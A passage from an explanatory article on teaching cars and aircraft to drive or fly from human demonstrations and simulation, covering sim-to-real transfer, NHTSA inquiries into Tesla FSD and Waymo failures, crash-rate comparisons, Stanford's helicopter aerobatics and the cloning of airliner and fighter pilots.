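When every car runs the same policy, any arrangement that avoids collisions earns the same reward. But a real driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. Engineers could add a penalty for failing to give way, but Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded at a stop line. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

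Several recent projects combine training in simulation with recorded human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably around people, and uses a model of human driving as part of the reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues add a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that recordings could make their policy more robust.

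*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another system trained without demonstrations, objects that penalising departures from human driving limits what self-play can discover. This is a reasonable concern for emergencies, where the best response may be one that no driver has recorded. But much of the skill in giving way at a junction is being predictable to other people.

### Closing the sim-to-real gap

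All of these results come from simulators. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody can claim their policy works in the physical world until someone has applied methods for transferring it there. The gap between simulation and the physical world has several causes, some easier to address than others.

Simulated images differ from real ones in lighting, texture and sensor noise, and a network can come to rely on such differences, as PilotNet's did. GIGAFLOW gives its policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users instead of images. On a real car, a perception program has to supply this information, and it will sometimes miss a cyclist behind a van. GIGAFLOW imitates such errors by hiding some information and adding noise, but Sisask and colleagues gave their policy perfect observations, which they list as a fundamental limitation.

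Training directly on images is slower, because the simulator has to draw them for every car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a compromise in which a fast simulator gives each car a simple camera-like view. The paper trains the policy with a form of DAgger, which needs less simulated driving than reinforcement learning.

Vehicle physics is another source. A real car may turn slightly less than the policy commands, and its tyres may slip. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. Instead of maximising the expected reward J in one simulator, training maximises its average over many:

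max over θ of E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

where ξ stands for the settings, such as friction or vehicle weight, drawn at random for each drive. A policy can no longer rely on one exact response from the car, so it has to keep correcting according to where the car actually goes.

Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so a command to turn the wheels 10 degrees might turn them anywhere from 9 to 11. Policies trained with this variation could at least drive in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way than in the training simulator, while policies trained without it made no meaningful progress there. This is good evidence that randomisation helps a policy transfer between simulators.

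Varying conditions in simulation helps only within the range that engineers choose. The Tartu team also varied the friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend of radius r is √(μgr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 30-metre bend, this range corresponds to about 52 to 70 kilometres an hour. On ice, μ can be around 0.1, which lowers the limit to about 20 kilometres an hour. Tartu has icy winters, but a policy trained on this range has no training on roads that slippery. Widening the range would cover ice, but a policy that can't detect which surface it is on might then drive at icy-road speeds even on dry roads.

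Other people's reactions are the hardest to randomise because, unlike a road's friction, they can't be described by a single number. Varying the rewards given to simulated drivers makes them behave differently. In the Tartu simulator, 49% of collisions involved a road user whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range. But these drivers still pursue the same few goals, only with different priorities. None of them flashes its headlights to let another car through or stops in the road because a passenger has dropped a phone.

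## Where have cars trained on human driving failed on public roads?

Public roads expose cars to low sun, power cuts and inattentive drivers, and simulated tests can't fully show how a car will cope with them. Many of the best-documented failures on public roads involve Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and remains responsible. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

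Tesla and Waymo both use recordings of human driving, but neither publishes its full training method. Tesla's release notes for FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, describe a single network for city streets trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Waymo's research papers describe combining imitation of human driving with reinforcement learning, but not how much the software on the road uses each.

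A crash can also have causes other than the training. Glare may blind the camera, the recognition software may miss an object, a warning may come too late, or the person supervising may not react. Imitating human drivers is the direct cause only if the learned policy had the information it needed and still produced a bad action.

### Glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, involving that death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then began an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead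 to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and NHTSA added six newer incidents to it. It was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation focuses on this software. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

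A late alert is nearly useless at high speed. At 105 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 105 metres to stop. At that speed the car covers 105 metres in 3.6 seconds, so if the alert comes one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver has touched the brake.

The visibility detector is a trained recogniser that has to balance missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose dangerous glare affects one minute of driving in a thousand. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Drivers may learn to ignore it, but if engineers make it less sensitive, it will miss more dangerous glare.

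In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the detector was wrong. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. The Associated Press (2026) reported this as Tesla saying that three crashes would not have happened, which is a much stronger claim. Even a timely alert prevents a crash only if the driver responds to it. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update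 or which cars had it.

Critics blame Tesla's decision to drop radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that fog and glare have little effect on radar. It quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla turned radar off because it made the combined signal noisier, and that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Radar could plausibly have helped in the crashes where FSD lost the vehicle ahead. It is less clear that it would have saved the pedestrian, because people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do.

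### Could copying have made the glare crashes worse?

The fatal crash is weak evidence against training on human driving. It happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so hand-written code probably still made many of the car's driving decisions.

Later versions could have learned to drive badly when glare blinds a camera, because they copied people who could still see. A person driving into a low sun can lower the visor, move their head and remember the lorry that was ahead a moment ago. If the driver reasonably keeps going at 105 kilometres an hour, the recording pairs that steady speed with an almost white image. A policy trained on many such pairs could learn not to slow down when the image turns white. DAgger has the same weakness when its expert can see more than the policy. Nobody outside Tesla can check whether Tesla's policy learned this, because that requires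 the training data.

A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation, because glare and fog are common and Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Tesla based its claim that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare" on that mileage, and NHTSA has asked it to justify the claim. At that rate, the fleet would meet a once-in-10-million-mile hazard every 70 minutes, which addresses the problem of rare events if Tesla can find and correctly label the recordings. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

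### Red lights and wrong lanes

A second inquiry is more relevant to the learned policy, because it concerns what FSD does at traffic lights and lane markings rather than in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened it on 7 October 2025, with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. These are the main types:

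| Alleged behaviour | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or misreading it | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some incidents appear in more than one row, and most of the complaints are drivers' own accounts.

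Similar violations can have different causes. A Houston driver's 2024 complaint that FSD was "not recognizing traffic signals" (Carrier Management, 2025) suggests that recognition failed. But at least some of the cars that crashed appear to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven into the junction. The software may have mistaken a green light for another lane as its own. Or it may have learned to follow the cars alongside instead of the light, as a policy could do because waiting drivers in recordings often set off just as those cars do. This would be the reverse of the copycat problem, in which a car never leaves the light.

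Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout or map data caused the software to make repeated errors. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but that doesn't show that the cars will do better at other junctions with similar layouts.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for data that would separate these explanations. The agency requested a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state what the system perceived, whether that was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do, and what it showed the driver. The fault lies in the decision if FSD correctly identified a red light and still planned to go, but the decision may have been reasonable if FSD mistook the red light for green.

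Tesla's answers have been slow to arrive. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and expected to complete the detailed answers for only ten incidents a week. NHTSA granted another partial extension in March, and La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the inquiry among Tesla's open problems in October. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold data it had marked as confidential in a submission on 22 incidents, so the public may not see all the evidence even after the answers arrive.

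NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's own robotaxis, which operate without a driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four alleged incidents and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles. The allegations rest on videos from social media, and the agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. A policy could easily copy speeding past schools from human drivers, because many of them do it, but the cars may also have missed a sign or used an out-of-date map.

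### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they depend less on a clear camera image. Their failures in unusual scenes have had other causes.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because some had driven past buses that were letting children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year. Five happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

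In Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the bus's lights and stop arm. Even without seeing those, a careful human driver who saw children getting off a yellow bus would probably have waited.

Copying human drivers could contribute to this kind of mistake. City buses stop often, and drivers should usually go around them. A school bus looks similar but requires drivers to wait, so a network trained on average driving has far more examples of passing a stopped bus than of waiting behind one. Some of the recorded drivers will also have passed school buses illegally. Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether its policy learned the error this way. The law on school buses is simple enough for engineers to write as a rule rather than rely on recordings to teach it, but it is hard to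 make sure the car recognises when the rule applies.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed.

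If 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, they can handle 40 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes for a worker.

Waymo's remote support worked for occasional problems but broke down when the whole fleet had the same problem at once. Tests of one car at one dark junction wouldn't have revealed this weakness. By Waymo's account, the cars could correctly interpret a dark signal, so the failure wasn't mainly one of copying human driving.

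### When the driver is the last safeguard

The driver is supposed to catch a Level 2 system's mistakes, which makes crashes harder to interpret. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating comma.ai's openpilot, software that owners can add to ordinary cars. Cars using it had crashed into stopped vehicles five times, killing three people and injuring 11, as Lambert reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

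This case could be especially informative about imitation because comma.ai trains its driving model on recordings of its users' driving and has published much of its code. But in many cars, openpilot leaves speed control to the manufacturer's cruise control, so the steering learned from drivers may have worked properly while a conventional system failed to brake. The driver also didn't stop the car in time.

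Reports of fatal Tesla crashes often leave out even more. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed its driver assistance was engaged when a car ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. In another New Jersey crash, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man (Lambert, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). The reports don't establish whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deadly crashes in November, again from partly redacted federal records.

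The system can be engaged during a crash without causing it. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this from the car's data. If he was right, the car failed to respond to cones, flares and emergency lights, and its driver monitoring neither kept him awake nor stopped the car.

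Tesla tells drivers to supervise FSD at all times, but some of its publicity encourages them not to. NHTSA lists a video that Musk shared of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. It also cites a Tesla post claiming that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such claims are less likely to take over when visibility is too poor for the camera, and taking over is difficult even for a driver who is paying attention.

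### Do these cars crash less often than people?

A list of failures can't show whether a car is more dangerous than a human driver, because people also run red lights and crash in fog. The best evidence in favour of automated driving comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with police records from the areas where its cars operated. They adjusted the human figures because police never hear about many crashes.

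Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, so Waymo couldn't improve its result by blaming other drivers. These large differences make it hard to argue that software trained partly on human driving must be at least as dangerous as the people whose driving it learned from.

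But the researchers worked for Waymo, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Most of the driving was on city streets in places with little snow or ice. Deaths are so rare that 56.7 million miles is too few to compare the two on fatal crashes alone. Crash rates also leave out some of the failures described above, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocking a junction during a power cut.

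Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In late 2025 the company claimed about one major collision for every 5 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one for about every 700,000 miles for American drivers generally. Like any supervised trial, this measures the driver together with the software, so the FSD figure leaves out crashes that the driver prevented.

Critics also object to comparing FSD with a single national average, because people choose where to use it. Suppose human drivers crash once in 5 million miles on motorways and once in a million elsewhere. If they drive half their miles on each, they crash once in about 1.7 million miles overall. A system that crashed at the same rates on each kind of road, but drove 90% of its miles on motorways, would crash once in about 3.6 million miles and so look more than twice as safe.

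Crash counts also depend on how an FSD crash is defined. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was active within five seconds before it, while NHTSA's visibility inquiry uses 15 seconds. If FSD creates a hazard and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, only NHTSA's definition includes the crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a better comparison. It is also auditing Tesla's crash reporting because numerous reports arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

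## Can an aircraft learn to fly from recorded pilots?

Researchers began copying pilots soon after ALVINN learned to steer a van. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues logged people flying a simulated aircraft along a fixed flight plan and turned the logs into an autopilot (*Learning to Fly*, 1992). Flying is harder to copy than driving in most ways, but a helicopter project at Stanford University produced some of the best evidence that a machine can outperform the person it learned from. The machine did this by learning what the pilot was trying to do instead of copying the stick movements.

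### A decision tree for each control

Sammut and colleagues used decision trees instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The first question might be whether the aircraft is below 2,000 feet, and the next whether the nose is more than 5 degrees up. The final answer might be a position for the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down. A program builds the tree from the log by finding the questions that best separate one control position from another.

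The team divided the flight into stages and built a separate tree for each control in each stage. The stages matter because the same reading can require opposite actions. At 300 feet, a pilot who has just taken off should keep climbing, while one who is about to land should keep descending. The team then tested the trees in a closed loop by having them fly the simulator in place of the pilot.

Mixing several pilots' logs made the results worse, because pilots have different styles. Suppose one pilot corrects a dropping wing at once with a small movement of the stick, and another waits until the wing has dropped 10 degrees and then moves the stick further. Both methods work, but a decision tree trained on both pilots could learn to wait like the second and then correct as gently as the first, and the wing would keep dropping.

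Even a decision tree trained on one pilot was fragile. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the later Stanford work, says that policies of this kind "fail miserably" when a disturbance puts the aircraft into a state missing from the training data, because they contain no information about how the aircraft works or what the pilot is trying to do.

Sammut later worked on both problems. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut split the task in two. One part of their system learned which goals the pilot was pursuing, such as a rate of climb or turn, and the other learned how to move the controls to reach a goal. The clone flew a simulated aircraft in turbulence and applied what it had learned to a flight path with new manoeuvres.

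Isaac and Sammut also improved the clone by allowing for the pilot's reaction time. If a pilot takes 0.3 seconds to respond and the log has ten rows a second, the situation that prompted each action is recorded three rows earlier. Morales and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, then used pilots' logs to find useful actions and added a phase of exploration. This was an early version of the method Waymo later used for cars, combining imitation with reinforcement learning.

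### How the Stanford helicopters learned aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported that a real radio-controlled helicopter had performed a flip, a roll and two kinds of fast circling flight by itself. They had used a pilot's flights to help work out how the helicopter responds and what to reward. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) described the finished method, which could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The helicopters weighed about 5 kilograms and were about 1.4 metres long.

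The team first needed a rough model of the helicopter's dynamics, meaning how it moves in response to the controls. The pilot flew for 20 minutes and included sudden stick movements, which reveal the response with less data than smooth flying. A computer logged the flight 100 times a second. For rolling from side to side, the model is

ṗ = Bp + Cu + D + w

where p is the rate of roll, ṗ is how quickly that rate is changing, u is the sideways position of the stick and w is random noise. The team fitted the numbers B, C and D to the log. Similar equations cover the other directions of movement. The model was good enough for hovering, but during aerobatics its vertical acceleration could be wrong by up to 3 g, or three times the acceleration due to gravity. One reason is that it leaves out the air that the rotor has already set in motion.

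The pilot then demonstrated the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept about five of the better attempts. None was perfect. During repeated flips on the spot, for example, the helicopter tended to drift from its starting position, and a program that copied one of these recordings would have copied the drift.

Averaging the recordings wouldn't have solved this. The pilot flew each attempt at a slightly different pace, so the same number of seconds in, the helicopter might be upright with its rotor pushing upwards in one recording and upside down with its rotor set the opposite way in another. The average of those two settings produces almost no thrust.

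Abbeel and colleagues instead treated each recording as an imperfect view of one manoeuvre that the pilot had intended. In simplified form, they assumed that

y_j = z_τ(j) + d_j + noise

z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + β_t + noise

Here y_j is row j of a recording, which contains the helicopter's state and control positions. The intended manoeuvre is z, and τ(j) is the moment in the manoeuvre that row j shows. The term d_j is the helicopter's slow, unintended drift. The second equation requires the intended manoeuvre to be physically possible according to the rough model f, plus a correction β_t for errors that appear consistently across the recordings.

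The program can't solve for all of this at once, so it alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess at the timing, it calculates the most likely intended manoeuvre, then holds that manoeuvre fixed and finds a better match in time for each recording. Speech recognition programs use the same matching technique to compare words spoken at different speeds. The team could also add the kind of advice an instructor gives a student, such as keeping a flip in one place or a loop in a vertical plane. The loops the program inferred were rounder and more consistent than the ones the pilot flew.

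Once the recordings lined up, they could also improve the dynamics model. The program fitted a separate model for each moment t of the manoeuvre, giving a row from moment t′ the weight

W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, a row half a second away gets 78% of the full weight and a row two seconds away gets only 2%. The model for the top of a loop therefore depends almost entirely on what the helicopter did near the top of its loops.

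Finally, a controller flew the manoeuvre, using a reward that fell with the square of the distance from the intended path and penalties for other errors and abrupt control movements. The team found that the standard way to learn the size of each penalty from demonstrations tended to produce dangerous settings at first, so they adjusted the penalties by hand. Twenty times a second, the controller recalculated the best commands for the next two seconds, starting from wherever the helicopter actually was.

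Each flight by the controller also provided new data for the dynamics model. In a long aerobatic display, the helicopter's typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres on the first flight and 1.75 metres after the team updated the model. Unlike DAgger, this method needs no expert labels, because the flight log already contains the helicopter's response to each command.

### Why this worked better than copying the stick

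Part of a pilot's stick movement during a flip performs the flip, and part corrects for a gust or the pilot's last mistake. A cloned policy has to reproduce both parts. The Stanford program could treat much of the correction as noise, because each recording contained different gusts and mistakes. Its controller then worked out new corrections for the conditions during the flight.

In one flight in strong wind, the helicopter was performing a "tic-toc", in which it swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The wind pushed it so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, but it still completed the manoeuvre. The controller could do this because it used a model to predict where each command would lead.

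The dynamics model also provides knowledge of how the vehicle responds, which the learner in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof lacks. Stanford's pilot made this knowledge easier to get by deliberately making sudden stick movements, which a pilot only demonstrating good flying would have no reason to do.

The demonstrations were still essential. The team's repeated attempts to write a path for the tic-toc by hand all failed, but the helicopter flew the path inferred from the pilot's demonstrations on its first attempt. For rolls on the spot, the new method reduced the spread in position from about 4.6 metres, with the team's earlier hand-written path, to about 2.3 metres. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

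The helicopter also learned a manoeuvre called chaos from a pilot who demonstrated only ordinary flips. In chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning at more than 300 degrees a second. However, the transfer depended on engineers, who rewrote the equations so that the controller tilted the rotor regardless of which way the nose pointed, then set the spin to a constant 320 degrees a second. They also had to correct for the 16 degrees the helicopter turns between commands at that speed.

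These successes came under favourable conditions. Cameras on the ground tracked the helicopter's position to within about 25 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, and a ground computer did the calculations. There were no obstacles to avoid, and each manoeuvre was specified in advance. The computer had control only while a safety pilot held down a switch. Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the controller can handle changes such as a heavier load, though they judged it nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres.

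### Landing without an engine

The same project includes a rare real-world test of a copied emergency procedure. When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can land by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning as the helicopter descends. Just above the ground, the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down and land gently.

The team recorded several autorotations and split them into three phases. During the glide, the controller held a forward speed of 8 metres a second, a descent of 5 metres a second and 1,150 rotor turns a minute, all typical of the pilot's flights. At 9 metres above the ground, it began the flare, which slows the helicopter. It followed the pilot's best demonstration, which the team had slowed down so that the helicopter would stop moving forward by the end. In the last half metre, it kept the helicopter level and let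 it settle as the rotor lost speed.

The helicopter made 25 landings this way without damage. From a height of 30 metres, it had only about four seconds before the flare had to start, so the landings are impressive evidence that a copied skill can work in a real emergency manoeuvre. But 25 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The team switched off the engine and then switched on the autorotation controller, so the tests didn't show whether the system could recognise an engine failure by itself. The tests also didn't require it to find somewhere to land.

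### A small network for each piloting task

Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London took a different approach with their Intelligent Autopilot System for airliners, developed between 2016 and 2021. They trained the system to copy the pilot's actions directly, but divided the work among many small networks. An early prototype had ten. *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) describes a version with 22, each handling one control or task, such as the throttle, flaps or brakes. A separate program manages them through the phases of the flight.

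The pilot flew X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, with a joystick and throttle made for home computers. A program recorded the flight readings and the pilot's actions every tenth of a second. Baomar, who isn't a pilot, had demonstrated the tasks himself for earlier versions. Those versions didn't fully behave like an experienced airline pilot, as they couldn't hold a chosen speed or rate of climb and set the flaps incorrectly. An experienced captain gave the demonstrations for the 2021 version.

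Baomar and Bentley report that single demonstrations were enough to train the system to fly a simulated airliner from one airport to another, including take-off and landing. Most of the car projects used far more data. Dividing the work among separate networks probably explains much of the difference, because a network that controls only the flaps has a much simpler relationship to learn than one that flies the whole aircraft from camera images. Airliners are also designed to be stable, so a small error has less effect than it would on a helicopter.

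One of the project's original aims was to handle emergencies such as engine failure. The system can detect several unusual conditions and change its behaviour, using separate networks for emergencies. The 2021 tests concentrated on landing in bad weather, including severe crosswinds, gusts, turbulence and wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction). Baomar and Bentley claim that the system landed in conditions that modern autopilots and even experienced pilots cannot handle.

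If the system did outperform its teacher, some of its skill must have come from something other than copying. Baomar and Bentley designed new networks to counter extreme weather using the rudder and ailerons, the surfaces that turn and roll the aircraft. The system also received readings directly from the simulator ten times a second and was not affected by fatigue.

The comparison could also be unfair to the human pilots, because a pilot at a desk can't feel a gust push the aircraft sideways, and a home joystick doesn't resist like an airliner's controls. The simulator's wind may also be more regular than a real storm's. The results justify testing the method further, but they don't show that it could land a real airliner in weather its captain couldn't handle.

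Baomar and Bentley rightly argue that small, separate networks are easier to check than one large one, which is a useful point. Their claim that they chose training data with patterns that guarantee the absence of unexpected behaviour is too strong. Testing each network separately doesn't show what happens when several of them respond to the same gust, or when a sensor gives a reading outside the training data. They do describe the system as a proof of concept rather than a mature autopilot.

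### Cloning fighter pilots

Aircraft designers need to know how a new aircraft will handle long before it flies, so they put pilots in simulators. But few pilots can fly a fighter at its limits, and their time is expensive. Designers therefore want clones of fighter pilots, which could repeat the same manoeuvre at dozens of speeds and heights. But the design keeps changing, and the clone has to change with it.

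*An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (Sever, Demir and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier Swedish studies of this problem, a 2021 thesis by Viktor Sandström and a 2022 paper by Sandström, Luotsinen and Oskarsson. Both moved cloned pilots between simulators where the aircraft responded differently, and both aimed for human-like flying. Choosing the inputs carefully reduced the training data the clones needed and helped them adapt faster. According to Sever and colleagues, both studies give little information about how the clones behave in situations missing from the demonstrations.

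Sever and colleagues tried to solve both problems with very few recordings from Turkish Aerospace Industries. They cloned two manoeuvres, the split-S and the chandelle. In a split-S, the pilot rolls the aircraft upside down and pulls it through a descending half-loop. In a chandelle, the pilot makes a steep climbing turn.

They started with the pilot's rates of roll, pitch and yaw instead of the control positions. A conventional controller reproduced those rates on a simulated F-16 at different speeds and altitudes, producing 56 simulated flights with 39,480 rows of data. A network then learned to copy the controller. As with ALVINN, most of the training examples were calculated rather than recorded from a person.

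The clone drifted from the intended path, so the team used a form of DAgger. The clone flew the F-16 while its rotation rates stayed close enough to the pilot's, and the controller took over when they didn't. After two rounds, the team moved the clone to a simulation of the Turkish company's own aircraft, freezing about 90% of the network's weights and retraining the rest on a single demonstration of 669 rows.

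The errors below are the average squared differences from the intended rotation rates, in radians squared per second squared:

| Policy | Simulated aircraft | Split-S | Chandelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | F-16 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| After one round of DAgger | F-16 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| After two rounds | F-16 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Retrained on one demonstration | Turkish aircraft | 0.005 | 0.023 |

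For the split-S, two rounds of DAgger reduced the typical error from about 22 degrees a second to about 6. The first round made the chandelle slightly worse, but after the second it was better than before DAgger.

The transfer results are weaker than Sever and colleagues suggest. They describe the retrained clone's chandelle as close to the original clone's, but its error was about 50% higher than the original's and more than four times the error after two rounds of DAgger. They also tested the retrained clone at the same speed and height as its single demonstration, so these figures don't show that it could fly the new aircraft in other conditions.

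When the team then made the aircraft heavier, the clone began both manoeuvres smoothly but couldn't finish either, so the smooth start didn't mean it had adapted to the extra weight.

The team repaired the clone with reinforcement learning. It left the cloned network unchanged and trained a second network to add a small correction:

A = A_clone + 0.1 A_correction

The elevator on the paper's F-16 moves up to 25 degrees each way, so such a limit would allow a correction of at most 2.5 degrees. The second network earned a reward for every moment it kept flying, minus a penalty for deviating from the pilot's rotation rates. If the differences in the three rates added up to 0.2 radians a second, it earned 80% of the maximum for that moment. A large deviation ended the simulation, so the network could earn no further reward.

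After one to two hours of training, the combined policy completed both manoeuvres in the heavier aircraft without a new demonstration. This is useful to a design office, which already has a simulator and knows what has changed. It would be less useful in flight, where an aircraft with a damaged wing or a shifted load can't train for an hour before responding. The correction also assumes that the pilot's original rotation rates still suit the heavier aircraft. If the extra weight means that the pilot should pull out of a dive earlier, a policy rewarded for matching the old recording will learn to pull out too late.

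### How flying differs from driving

All of these projects had far fewer recordings to learn from than Waymo's scaling study did. Ordinary drivers produce useful recordings every time they use their cars. Airliners record their flights too, but an autopilot usually does much of the flying, so those recordings contain less human piloting to copy than their length suggests. The scarcity of recordings is one reason the more successful flight projects relied on equations of motion, conventional controllers or a careful division of the task instead of one large network.

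Recordings of real emergencies are even scarcer, but a captain can safely demonstrate an engine fire in a simulator as often as necessary. These recordings are only as accurate as the simulator, though, and simulators are hardest to get right at the limits of what an aircraft can do. The Stanford team could correct its model's errors in aerobatics with data from real flights through the same manoeuvres, but nobody can safely collect such data for an airliner that has lost part of its tail.

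A policy also has less time to recover when it is flying an aircraft. A helicopter, like a multirotor drone, needs constant correction to stay upright, and even a stable aeroplane must keep moving fast enough for its wings to hold it up. Since an aircraft can't stop and wait for help, the safest response to a failure is often another difficult manoeuvre, such as an autorotation.

Flying is easier to copy than driving in that, at a safe height, there are no parked vans or pedestrians, and the aircraft's instruments record most of what the pilot was responding to. The pilot's intention can often be written down as a path through the air, which is why the Stanford method worked so well. That advantage disappears close to the ground because the right path there depends on trees, wires and buildings that the flight log doesn't record.

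## Do small drones trained on demonstrations cope with unfamiliar places?

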